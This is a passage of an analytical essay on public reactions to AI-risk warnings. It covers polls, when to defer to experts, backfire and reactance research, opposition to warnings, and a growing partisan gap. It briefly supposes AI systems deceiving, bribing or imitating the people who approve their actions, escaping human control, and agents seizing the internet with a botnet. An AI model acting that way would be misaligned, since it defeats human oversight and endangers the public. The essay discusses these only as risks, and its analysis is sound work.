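| Warnings of July and September 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| Warnings of July and September 2026 | AI is moving too fast (The Economist and YouGov) | 71% in May | 71% in October |

Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 Americans on 2 and 3 June 2023, just after the extinction statement, and repeated its April question about daily worry. The share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. Elsey and Moss calculated that a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than an April one 52% of the time, counting ties as half. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

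The other events between those two polls, including Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, were mostly alarming, so unless reassuring news offset them, the statement's own effect on worry must have been small too. But many people may not have heard about the statement within four days. The November poll allowed more time, and concern about extinction was still no higher than in April, with 18% "very concerned" compared with 19% before.

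No comparable poll exists for the pause letter, because YouGov began asking about extinction only after the letter appeared. Pew's 14-point rise in general concern covers a period that includes both 2023 statements, but also the spread of ChatGPT. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found that, after six years of tracking, the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival had suddenly risen. YouGov mentioned both the new technology and the extinction statement as background.

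The British result is consistent with the small change in Americans' daily worry. Asking people to pick the top threats to humanity measures whether AI comes to mind as a threat. The extinction statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which could lead more people to name it as a threat without making them worry much more from day to day.

Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after two more recent warnings, "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's resignation. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before either warning, and was 53% in September 2026, after both. The share could have risen further, since 34% still expected more good than harm.

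The superintelligence statement appeared in October 2025, during the 11-point rise. The Future of Life Institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the statement's demand, but agreement measured afterward doesn't show that the statement changed anyone's mind. Concern about work explains the rise at least as well. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the statement was not about jobs.

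Quinnipiac's question was also poorly suited to measuring the effect of the September warnings. Someone who read Hubinger's estimate and became frightened of extinction might still expect AI to help with everyday tasks. Quinnipiac did ask about human survival in September, when 73% were concerned, but it hadn't asked that question in March. YouGov found in September that liberals had become much more concerned about extinction since 2023, but that rise could have happened at any time in those three years.

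### Other events in the same weeks

Even a large shift in opinion after a letter would be hard to attribute to the letter, because warnings tend to arrive with other news. OpenAI released GPT-4 about a week before the pause letter. In 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" came seven days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Around the time Coxon resigned, Anthropic revealed a fourth security incident involving its models, as Manx Radio reported. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had chosen not to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to its newest model. A day after Amodei's essay, Trump dismissed the warnings, which may have pushed opinion the other way.

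Frightening incidents and rapid progress lead people to sign letters and resign, but they can also alarm the public directly. If concern rises after a letter, the incident that prompted the letter may have caused the rise too. Several people Nolan quoted in July linked the employees' statement to their unease about how AI was developing, and the break-in had caused alarm both inside and outside the companies.

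Rival statements make the public's reaction even harder to interpret. Willison recounts that shortly before "Pacing the Frontier", other technology companies signed an open letter defending AI models that anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it, and published its own position three days later. Someone following the news that week would have seen some experts asking for ways to slow AI down and others praising the benefits of sharing it freely.

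An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could show everyone the same statement, add the signatories' names for a random half, and tell a random half of each group about the Hugging Face break-in. They could then compare the effects of the names and the incident, and see whether the names matter more to people who know what prompted the signatories to sign. A study with a few thousand participants could detect an effect of the size that YouGov's test was too small to confirm.

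## When is it reasonable to defer to prominent figures?

It is reasonable to defer to a prominent figure's warning about AI if that person would have been much less likely to give it had the danger been small. Few people can check a technical argument about AI for themselves, so most have to judge whether to defer. They also have to choose whom to believe, because prominent figures disagree. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

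### Judging experts without being one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well they answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson can't check most of what two experts say in a debate, but may notice that one answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can seem better informed than they are.

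Credentials are harder to use for AI risk because it isn't clear which expertise matters. People who build language models know how they work, but the danger also depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond. Field found that many skilled AI researchers know little about AI safety research, while safety researchers may have chosen their work because they were already worried. Goldman points out that a whole discipline can share a bias, for instance if its members exaggerate their evidence to attract funding.

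Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. In 2001 a layperson couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. A correct forecast of human extinction would leave no one to confirm it, so people who make such forecasts can only build a track record on other predictions.

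Some philosophers think this approach is mistaken. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can settle such disputes by assessing the experts. But someone who can't tell which expert is right can still avoid adopting the most extreme estimate just because it is the most famous.

### One expert or ten

Simple arithmetic shows how much an expert's warning should change a person's mind. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger from AI is high, and then an expert sounds the alarm. The reader believes that such an expert would be 60% likely to be alarmed if the danger were high and 20% likely if it were low, so alarm is three times as likely if the danger is high.

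A reader might picture 100 possible worlds, with the danger high in 5 and low in 95. The expert is alarmed in 3 of the 5 high-danger worlds and 19 of the 95 low-danger ones. The danger is therefore high in 3 of the 22 worlds where the expert is alarmed, or about 14%. The warning nearly triples the reader's estimate from 5%, but the danger is still probably low.

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. The reader's odds start at 1 to 19, and each independent warning triples them. Two warnings make them 9 to 19, which is a probability of 32%. Ten make them 59,049 to 19, or more than 99.9%.

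However, if the other nine experts just repeat the first, they would sound the alarm whether or not the first one was right, so their warnings add no evidence and the reader's estimate should stay at 14%.

Goldman proved a more general version of this result. What matters is how much likelier the second expert is to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

new odds = 1/19 × 3 × *r*

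Once one expert is alarmed, the evidence from a second expert's warning depends on *r*, the chance that the second expert agrees if the danger is high divided by the chance that they agree if it is low. If *r* is 1, the second warning adds no evidence about the danger, even if the second expert agrees with the first only 40% of the time.

When experts share an argument, *r* can still be above 1, because each expert can check it. Suppose the second expert would accept the first one's argument 90% of the time if the danger were high, but only 60% of the time if it were low, because they would sometimes spot the flaw. Then *r* is 1.5, and the reader's estimate should rise to 19%. Ten experts who rely on the same argument leave that estimate near 14% only if none of them was more likely to accept the argument when it was right than when it was wrong.

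In *When experts disagree*, David Coady rejects Goldman's principle that experts who aren't independent add no weight, and says Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle may not hold when people choose whom to follow. If a hundred capable engineers each examine several experts' records and all decide to follow the same one, their choice is evidence about that expert, even if they then repeat everything the expert says.

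Independence also requires more than reaching conclusions separately. Wright (2024) observes in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that ten identical experts who do this are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Experts with different skills are more useful because they can catch different mistakes. They may do even better if they talk to each other and each judges the others' reasons instead of just accepting their conclusions.

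Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio reached their concerns about AI only partly independently. They gave different reasons for their alarm, but both were reacting to the same generation of chatbots, and they had worked in the same field for decades. Bengio's alarm should therefore add some weight to Hinton's, but less than if the two had never heard of each other.

### Signatures and silence

Readers of an open letter see who signed it but usually not who was asked and declined, which can make a great difference. In the example above, an expert had a 40% chance of staying calm if the danger was high and an 80% chance if it was low, so each calm expert halves the odds that the danger is high. The table shows what the reader should think after hearing from ten independent experts.

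| Alarmed | Calm | Probability that the danger is high |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1% |
| 4 | 6 | 6% |
| 5 | 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 10 | 0 | Over 99.9% |

If four of the ten signed a letter and the reader knew nothing about the other six, the signatures would raise the probability from 5% to 81%. Learning that the other six were calm would lower it to 6%.

Not signing a letter about AI risk is weaker evidence against the risk than being unworried about it, because some experts share the concern but dislike the wording, fear their employer's reaction or never see the invitation. A survey is more useful than a letter here because it asks worried and unworried experts the same question, even if many don't reply.

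When public figures cite a statement signed by experts, they sometimes overlook the experts who didn't sign it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises how António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, responded to the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He said scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat, without mentioning the deep divisions among them. Readers of the statement also couldn't tell how many signatories had reached their view independently.

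### The dispute over Yudkowsky

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay, "Death with Dignity", that treated extinction from AI as virtually certain. It set off a debate about deference among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

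Garfinkel's case rested mainly on Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power. AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had large gaps, although Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% even then.

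Garfinkel said openly that he had selected Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a complete list would look better. A list selected this way can show that someone has made serious mistakes, but not how often. Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly weighed these failures against Yudkowsky's long experience, but he still thought they suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He also noted that "Death with Dignity" drew a big reaction though it contained no significant new arguments, so readers must have been responding partly to the fact that Yudkowsky believed its claims.

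Garfinkel also stood by his view that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of it. Pioneers may be early because they are overconfident, and they may become attached to their theories. People who first dismissed an idea and later accepted it have at least shown some openness. His example is Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism who publicly dismissed AI risk, then changed his mind and analysed why he had been wrong. This is a reason to give converts' views extra weight, unless they converted because their friends did.

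The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed track record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Many people with cleaner records have never made a bold prediction. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better at this than almost anyone.

Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can still give unreliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used pandemic prevention as an example. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing extinction from a pandemic is almost pointless, since it would matter in only one world in 10,000, while someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% should value the same work at half what it would otherwise be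 worth.

Ngo developed his position in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), which recommends deferring to people's advice instead of their probability estimates. Good forecasters don't always give good advice. In the earlier discussion, he had imagined a version of the inventor Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts what will drive AI progress but believes that nobody can influence the future, so it would be foolish to ask him what to do.

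Ngo's approach makes sense for a researcher or funder who has time to study several ways of thinking about AI. Someone who reads "virtually certain" in a headline has little more than the estimate, so Garfinkel's concern about its reliability applies more directly to them.

### Deference that looks like agreement

Deference is harder to detect when people don't mention it. Suppose ten colleagues put the risk of extinction at 20%, but nine of them got the figure from the tenth. A newcomer who asks around will hear ten matching estimates and may take them for ten independent judgements. If the tenth colleague later lowers the estimate to 10%, the others may go on saying 20% for months.

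Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, warned about both problems and suggested that people say when they are deferring. *Dangers of deference* adds that people who defer to one another count the same evidence several times and make the same mistakes. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, reported often meeting highly involved effective altruists who still deferred on major questions, such as which causes and careers to choose.

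None of these posts measured how much of the concern about AI came from deference. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's post thought the movement's habits were surprisingly healthy, but suspected that experts on existential risk are partly selected for their beliefs, which would be a problem even if nobody deferred. People who examine the arguments and find them weak usually work on something else, so those who remain will mostly agree.

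### Does being right about progress make someone right about danger?

Bregman, who became alarmed partly because of other people's forecasts, asks readers to imagine two groups of experts, one that sounds reasonable but has been wrong about AI for a decade and another that sounds insane but has been right. Dylan Matthews makes a similar case in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). Matthews first attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015 and now works for the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy.

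The argument works well against people who dismissed AI risk because they thought AI would never amount to much. They were wrong about that, so they should reconsider their conclusion about the risk. The argument also gives everyone else a reason to listen to the people who saw the progress coming.

But forecasting what AI will be able to do is different from forecasting whether it will destroy us. Suppose catastrophe requires AI to become extremely powerful and then to escape human control with fatal results. A reader who gives the first step a 30% chance, and the second a 2% chance if the first happens, puts the overall risk at 0.6%. If the forecasters' record persuades the reader to raise the first step to 90%, the overall risk rises only to 1.8%. To go much higher, the reader would need evidence about the second step.

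In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the sceptics and the concerned group had similar expectations of powerful AI, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe stayed far apart. Because both groups expected similar progress, a good record of predicting AI progress can't settle their disagreement about risk. People's accuracy in the institute's earlier tournament also didn't predict their estimates of long-term risk.

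Bregman's two groups also leave out people who expected rapid progress and welcomed it. Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, was an optimist. If foreseeing AI's progress is enough to make someone trustworthy about its consequences, Kurzweil's optimism deserves trust as well.

The choice of predictions matters too. Garfinkel counted Yudkowsky's failures on nanotechnology and the date of superhuman AI, while Bregman counted Daniel Kokotajlo's successes on chatbots and agents. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both warn of extinction, so a reader could reach opposite conclusions about people who hold that view depending on which forecaster they chose. Predictions about AI systems deceiving people or evading control would be a better test than predictions about the systems' abilities because they bear more directly on danger, though they would not show whether such behaviour leads to extinction.

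A forecaster's reputation can also make people trust claims it doesn't support. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang complains that *AI 2027* emphasized its team's forecasting credentials, and thinks this misleads people who haven't thought much about AI. The scenario is very detailed, and a good record on some of its details doesn't make the rest likely.

### Company leaders as witnesses

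Warnings usually count for more when they go against the speaker's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 paper in which Friedberg and colleagues compared studies of new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A drug company's unfavourable report on its own product is therefore unusual and worth taking seriously.

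It seems to follow that people should take AI company leaders very seriously when they say their products might kill everyone. Critics reply that such warnings serve the leaders' interests. The Spectator's *No sacred cows* calls catastrophising about AI an "elite boondoggle" and counts technology company founders among those who benefit. Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, argues that most people who call AI dangerous do so because it makes them important. Saying that a product could end the world also makes it sound powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Others, such as the engineer Ian Duncan, worry that large companies will use fear to shut out competitors, for example through rules that only they can afford to follow.

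If a leader would give the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the warning isn't evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. Leaders who reassure the public have interests too, since they have products to sell and regulations to avoid.

One way to judge AI company leaders' motives is to check when they started warning about AI risk. Scott Alexander notes that some did so before they had companies, so they can't have started in order to promote their products. Promotion might still explain why they repeat the warning so often, or why they talk about some dangers more than others.

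It also helps to check whether AI company leaders' statements and proposals serve their own companies. "Our model is extremely powerful" is close to an advertisement, and a demand for expensive licences might hurt small rivals more than the company that proposes it. But a limit on the largest models would hurt the leading companies most, and Dario Amodei's proposal to admit outside evaluators would expose Anthropic's own failures. Leaders who warn about AI also keep building it. They may not believe their warnings, or they may believe them but expect rivals to build it anyway.

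Messer himself relies on evidence that goes against its source's apparent interest. He cites a March 2026 paper by Anthropic's economists, who found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and says it deserves attention because Anthropic sells the frightening story. That reasoning is fair, but it also weakens his general charge, because a company that wanted only to spread fear would have had little reason to publish the paper.

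Employees who resign can be better witnesses to the danger of AI than their bosses. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up Anthropic shares when he left, which is evidence that he was sincere. But sincere people can be wrong, and thousands of his colleagues stayed.

The people who know enough to testify often all have some interest in the outcome. In *Living with Ignorance*, Alexander Guerrero points out that lacking good grounds to trust an expert isn't the same as having good grounds to distrust them. A listener who knows nothing about a chief executive's motives can give the executive's warning some weight and look for people with different interests who say the same thing.

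Most Americans go further than that and distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 3% trusted them "a lot", 21% "some", 29% "not so much", and 45% not at all. The poll also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. They may have believed the warnings despite who gave them, or become worried for other reasons. Some may distrust the leaders because those leaders are building something they themselves call dangerous. The poll asked about trust in general, so we can't tell from it how many people believe the leaders when they talk about risk. But 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, so few people seem willing to take the companies' word that their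 products are safe.

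## Do warnings provoke a backlash or split people by party?

Warnings about AI have provoked a vocal backlash, and by autumn 2026 Democrats were much more worried about the technology than Republicans. But there is little sign of a backfire effect, in which hearing a warning makes people less worried. A backlash and a party gap can both arise without anyone becoming less worried.

### The search for backfire effects

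The belief that persuasion often backfires comes largely from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave people mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, and added a correction to some. One correction said that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the US invasion. Conservatives who read it became more convinced that the weapons had existed. This may be because people argue with unwelcome information in their heads and come away with more reasons for their original view.

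*Processing political misinformation* recounts that Nyhan and Reifler found the Iraq result in 2005 but did not reproduce it in 2006, when the correction persuaded conservatives. They suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by then.

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood then looked for backfire effects on a much larger scale. In their early results, reported by Poynter (2016), 8,100 people saw corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Beliefs moved away from the correction on only one topic, the Iraqi weapons, and simpler wording removed the effect. The project eventually covered 52 contentious issues, according to Collins's *Is there a “backfire effect”?* Flynn and Li's summary of the published study reports no backfire in any experiment, even when the false claim came from a politician of the participant's own party. Most people apparently don't make the effort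 to argue with a correction.

Attempts to reproduce other backfire effects have also failed. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) followed up a 2017 study in which correcting vaccine myths had seemed to strengthen belief in them. It found no such effect, either from repeating a myth or from frightening people.

Studies still occasionally find backfires. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* found some evidence that a climate message made left-wing participants less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways. But it also notes that demand effects, or the noise from measuring an attitude with a single question, can create the appearance of a backfire where there is none.

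This research applies only partly to AI. People might push back harder against a warning about extinction than against a correction about a fact that experts have checked, because the warning is a forecast that a reasonable person may doubt.

Even so, the main experiments on AI warnings didn't find that they backfired. The extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested on thousands of people either raised concern or made no clear difference to it, and all three of Johanna's articles increased support for regulation. In AI Impacts' main poll, 15% of participants lowered their estimates of the danger after reading an argument, but this may partly be because some people give a slightly different number each time they answer. The larger falls among people who also saw counterarguments suggest that the counterarguments persuaded them, not that the warnings backfired. In Engagious' *AI message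 testing August 2026* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei failed to convince conservatives, which is not the same as turning them against the message.

But an average can hide a backfire in a small group. If nine readers in ten raised their estimate by three percentage points and the tenth lowered it by ten, the average would still rise by 1.7 points. To find such a group, researchers would have to measure people's enthusiasm for technology in advance, then randomly show a warning to half of the enthusiasts and half of everyone else. Enthusiasts are the most likely to react against a warning, so an experiment on a few hundred of them would be more informative than another large survey of the general public.

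### Irritation without reversal

People can resist a message without moving away from it. Psychologists call one form of resistance reactance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* explains reactance theory, which holds that people want to be free to choose their opinions and behaviour, and feel driven to restore that freedom when a message seems to threaten it. They may do so by rejecting the message, even if they would have accepted the same point from someone less pushy.

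Researchers measure reactance by asking people how they felt about a message. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, asked people to rate statements such as "The message tried to pressure me" and to report how irritated or angry they felt and whether their thoughts while watching had been mostly negative. It combined anger and negative thoughts into a reactance score and treated the feeling of pressure as the cause of reactance.

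Frightening messages seem especially likely to provoke reactance. *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements* cites research by Dillard, Kim and Li on frightening advertisements that called for policies against sugary drinks. The advertisements would have been 17% more persuasive without reactance, so one that raised support for a policy by 10 points might otherwise have raised it by 11.7. Reactance weakened the advertisements but didn't reverse their effect. However, Dillard and colleagues also found that fear could erode support for further restrictions on the drinks.

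Reactance to AI warnings may depend on what the speaker asks people to do. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might resent a demand to give it up more than a description of the break-in at Hugging Face. But Johanna's frightening article won the most support for a pause of the three, so any reactance among its readers was too weak to cancel its effect.

### Organised opposition

Opposition to AI warnings predates the warnings of 2026. In October 2023, seven months after the open letter calling for a pause, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that technology is the main source of human progress and that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He called such deaths "a form of murder" and listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies.

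Andreessen's best point is that delay kills people too. Suppose a million people died because a one-year pause made new medicines arrive later. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. People who think the danger is real would readily accept that trade. A critic can reply that a pause might not lower the risk, or might raise it by letting a less careful country take the lead. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a pause would make extinction less likely.

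Opponents of strict AI rules have also put money into politics. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who prefer light national rules to a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. The spending against regulation is a backlash, but it isn't evidence that warnings put voters off, because companies have little reason to campaign against rules that voters already reject.

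The warnings of September 2026 drew new criticism. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the public conversation of the previous ten days absurd and irresponsible. He thinks those who build the most advanced AI live in an echo chamber and have limited experience of the world outside it, so people should treat them as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong".

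Sharp's strongest argument is about practical obstacles. Making a biological weapon that could kill billions would be very difficult. Several people normally have to approve the launch of a nuclear weapon, and even Russia's "dead hand" system, which is meant to retaliate if the country's leaders are dead, reportedly needs a person to activate it. Most large banks keep offline backups of their records. Warnings that ignore these obstacles deserve Sharp's criticism. But requiring human approval protects people only if an AI system can't deceive, bribe or imitate the person who gives it.

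He also points to false alarms. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought that GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, was too dangerous to release. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%. For comparison, Messer cites US unemployment of 4.3% in May 2026 and 4.5% in August, and a Danish study of 25,000 employees and 7,000 firms that found no sign that AI had raised unemployment. Amodei's forecast may still come true, but a listener can reasonably trust his next one a little less.

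Sharp's complaint that the fears are "vague and unfalsifiable" is weaker. It applies to the claim that AI may kill everyone some day, but not to Amodei's warning, in September 2026, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Within a year or so, security experts should be able to judge whether AI has come anywhere near that. Sharp also can't consistently say that a warning was wrong and that nothing could prove it wrong.

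Messer adds that the warnings keep changing. He says prominent people predicted mass unemployment in the decade to 2023, then switched to superintelligence and extinction late that year, after the jobs survived. But Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of superintelligence in 2008, and the pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in the first half of 2023. Some people may have changed their warnings, but others had been warning about extinction all along. Messer's evidence on employment is much better than his history, though we can't tell from low unemployment whether people could control a far more capable AI system.

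Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. Hoes and Gilardi found no good evidence that individual readers are distracted in this way, though their experiments couldn't test whether newsrooms or parliaments are.

### What the White House said

President Donald Trump was the most powerful critic of the warnings, though his tone changed several times in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, he rejected a slowdown because the United States was leading China. He blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject (Hendrix) and called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence,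 Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

In early November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails on AI as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

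Trump's position changed less than these headlines suggest. When he rejected a slowdown in September, he also said "we can put guardrails", and he was still rejecting strong regulation in November. The clearest change is that he stopped treating the danger as imaginary and began to present it as manageable. A supporter who took cues from him would have heard his message about the risk change within ten weeks, while his message about regulation stayed roughly the same.

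Hendrix, citing the Washington Post, notes that Democrats, meanwhile, "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack in the midterm elections. By then, voters could tell where each party stood on regulation.

### A party gap opens

Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction in 2023, when YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals and slipped to 44% among conservatives, a one-point drop that could easily be chance. If three years of warnings had backfired among conservatives, their concern should have fallen further, unless something else was pushing it up.

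Most of the rise among liberals probably came in the last few months of that period. In April 2026, 45% of all Americans were concerned about extinction from AI, about the same as in 2023. If liberals had already reached 61% by then and conservatives had not changed, moderates would have had to become much less concerned. A few weeks earlier, YouGov had found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology of any kind, not just AI, ending the human race.

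General concern about AI used to be higher among Republicans. In 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025, the share had fallen to 50% among Republicans and risen to 51% among Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). This change came well before the warnings of 2026, so they can't have started it.

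The parties were still fairly close in the winter of 2025–26. Clearer Thinking found in October 2025 that people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) found that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans in February and March 2026 expected AI to affect the country negatively. By the autumn the gaps were much wider. The AP-NORC figures below come from Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the others come from Hendrix and YouGov.

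| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| The Economist and YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should stop or slow down | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| The Economist and YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
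| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The Economist and YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% | 23 |

The best comparison is between the two polls that asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. In four months, the share who said it was rose by 11 points among Democrats and fell by 7 among Republicans, widening the gap between the parties from 5 points to 23. If each poll included about 500 people from each party, chance could explain the Republican fall but not the 18-point change in the gap. The October poll covered only registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely than other adults, so part of the change may be due to the difference in samples.

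### How party cues work

Political scientists have a well-developed explanation for gaps like this, which John Zaller set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message influences people only if they receive it and then accept it. Zaller argued that people tend to reject messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. They often notice it because of who is speaking, which is how an elite cue works.

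A simple version of the model multiplies two probabilities:

chance of being persuaded = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Suppose Democratic politicians start warning about AI. A Republican who follows politics closely might be 90% likely to hear the warning but only 10% likely to accept it once they hear it, for a 9% chance of being persuaded. One who follows politics casually might be 50% likely to hear it and 40% likely to accept it, for a total of 20%. One who ignores politics might be 10% likely to hear it and 70% likely to accept it, for a total of 7%. In this example, the casual follower is the most likely to be persuaded.

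When leaders of both parties agree, people have no partisan reason to resist, and those who pay the most attention change their views the most. When the leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart. Pollsters could test this by checking whether the party gap in views about AI is widest among people who follow politics closely.

If Trump's supporters are calm about AI, they might have adopted his view, or people who were already calm might have come to support him. Gabriel Lenz studied this kind of question in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys that interviewed the same voters repeatedly. He found that voters usually chose a politician first and adopted the politician's policies afterwards. They were much less likely to switch to a politician who shared their existing views.

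AI is a good candidate for this kind of influence. Few Americans rank it among their main concerns, so not many are likely to change parties over it, and most people can't judge the technical arguments themselves. The timing also fits, since the partisan gap over whether AI was advancing too quickly was small in June and large in early October, after Trump had dismissed the warnings and Democrats had begun campaigning on the issue.

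A YouGov poll from May and June 2026 suggests that people can agree on ideas about AI when they don't know whose ideas they are. YouGov showed respondents statements adapted from remarks by Pope Leo XIV and AI leaders, without naming anyone. The pope's statement was that AI can't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. 83% agreed, and people who disliked the pope agreed about as often as people who liked him. Only 22% agreed with Yudkowsky's statement that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence, while 50% disagreed. YouGov didn't show a second group the same statements with the names attached, so we can't tell from the poll how much the names would have mattered.

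Party cues explain the change among independents less well, since independents have no party leader to follow. The share of them who thought AI was advancing too quickly rose from 59% to 74% between June and October, a larger rise than among Democrats. Incidents and insiders' warnings may have alarmed Democrats and independents, while Trump's dismissal kept Republicans from becoming more worried but didn't raise concern among anyone else.

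Partisans also don't have much faith in their own party on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten in each party trust neither. Neither party clearly leads on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times and Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small advantage on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant one.

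### Distrust of the government and fear of China

Another possible explanation, besides party cues, is that Democrats worry more about AI because they don't trust the Trump administration to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) supports this idea. Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Distrust of AI companies changed less, rising from 59% to 65% among Democrats and falling from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

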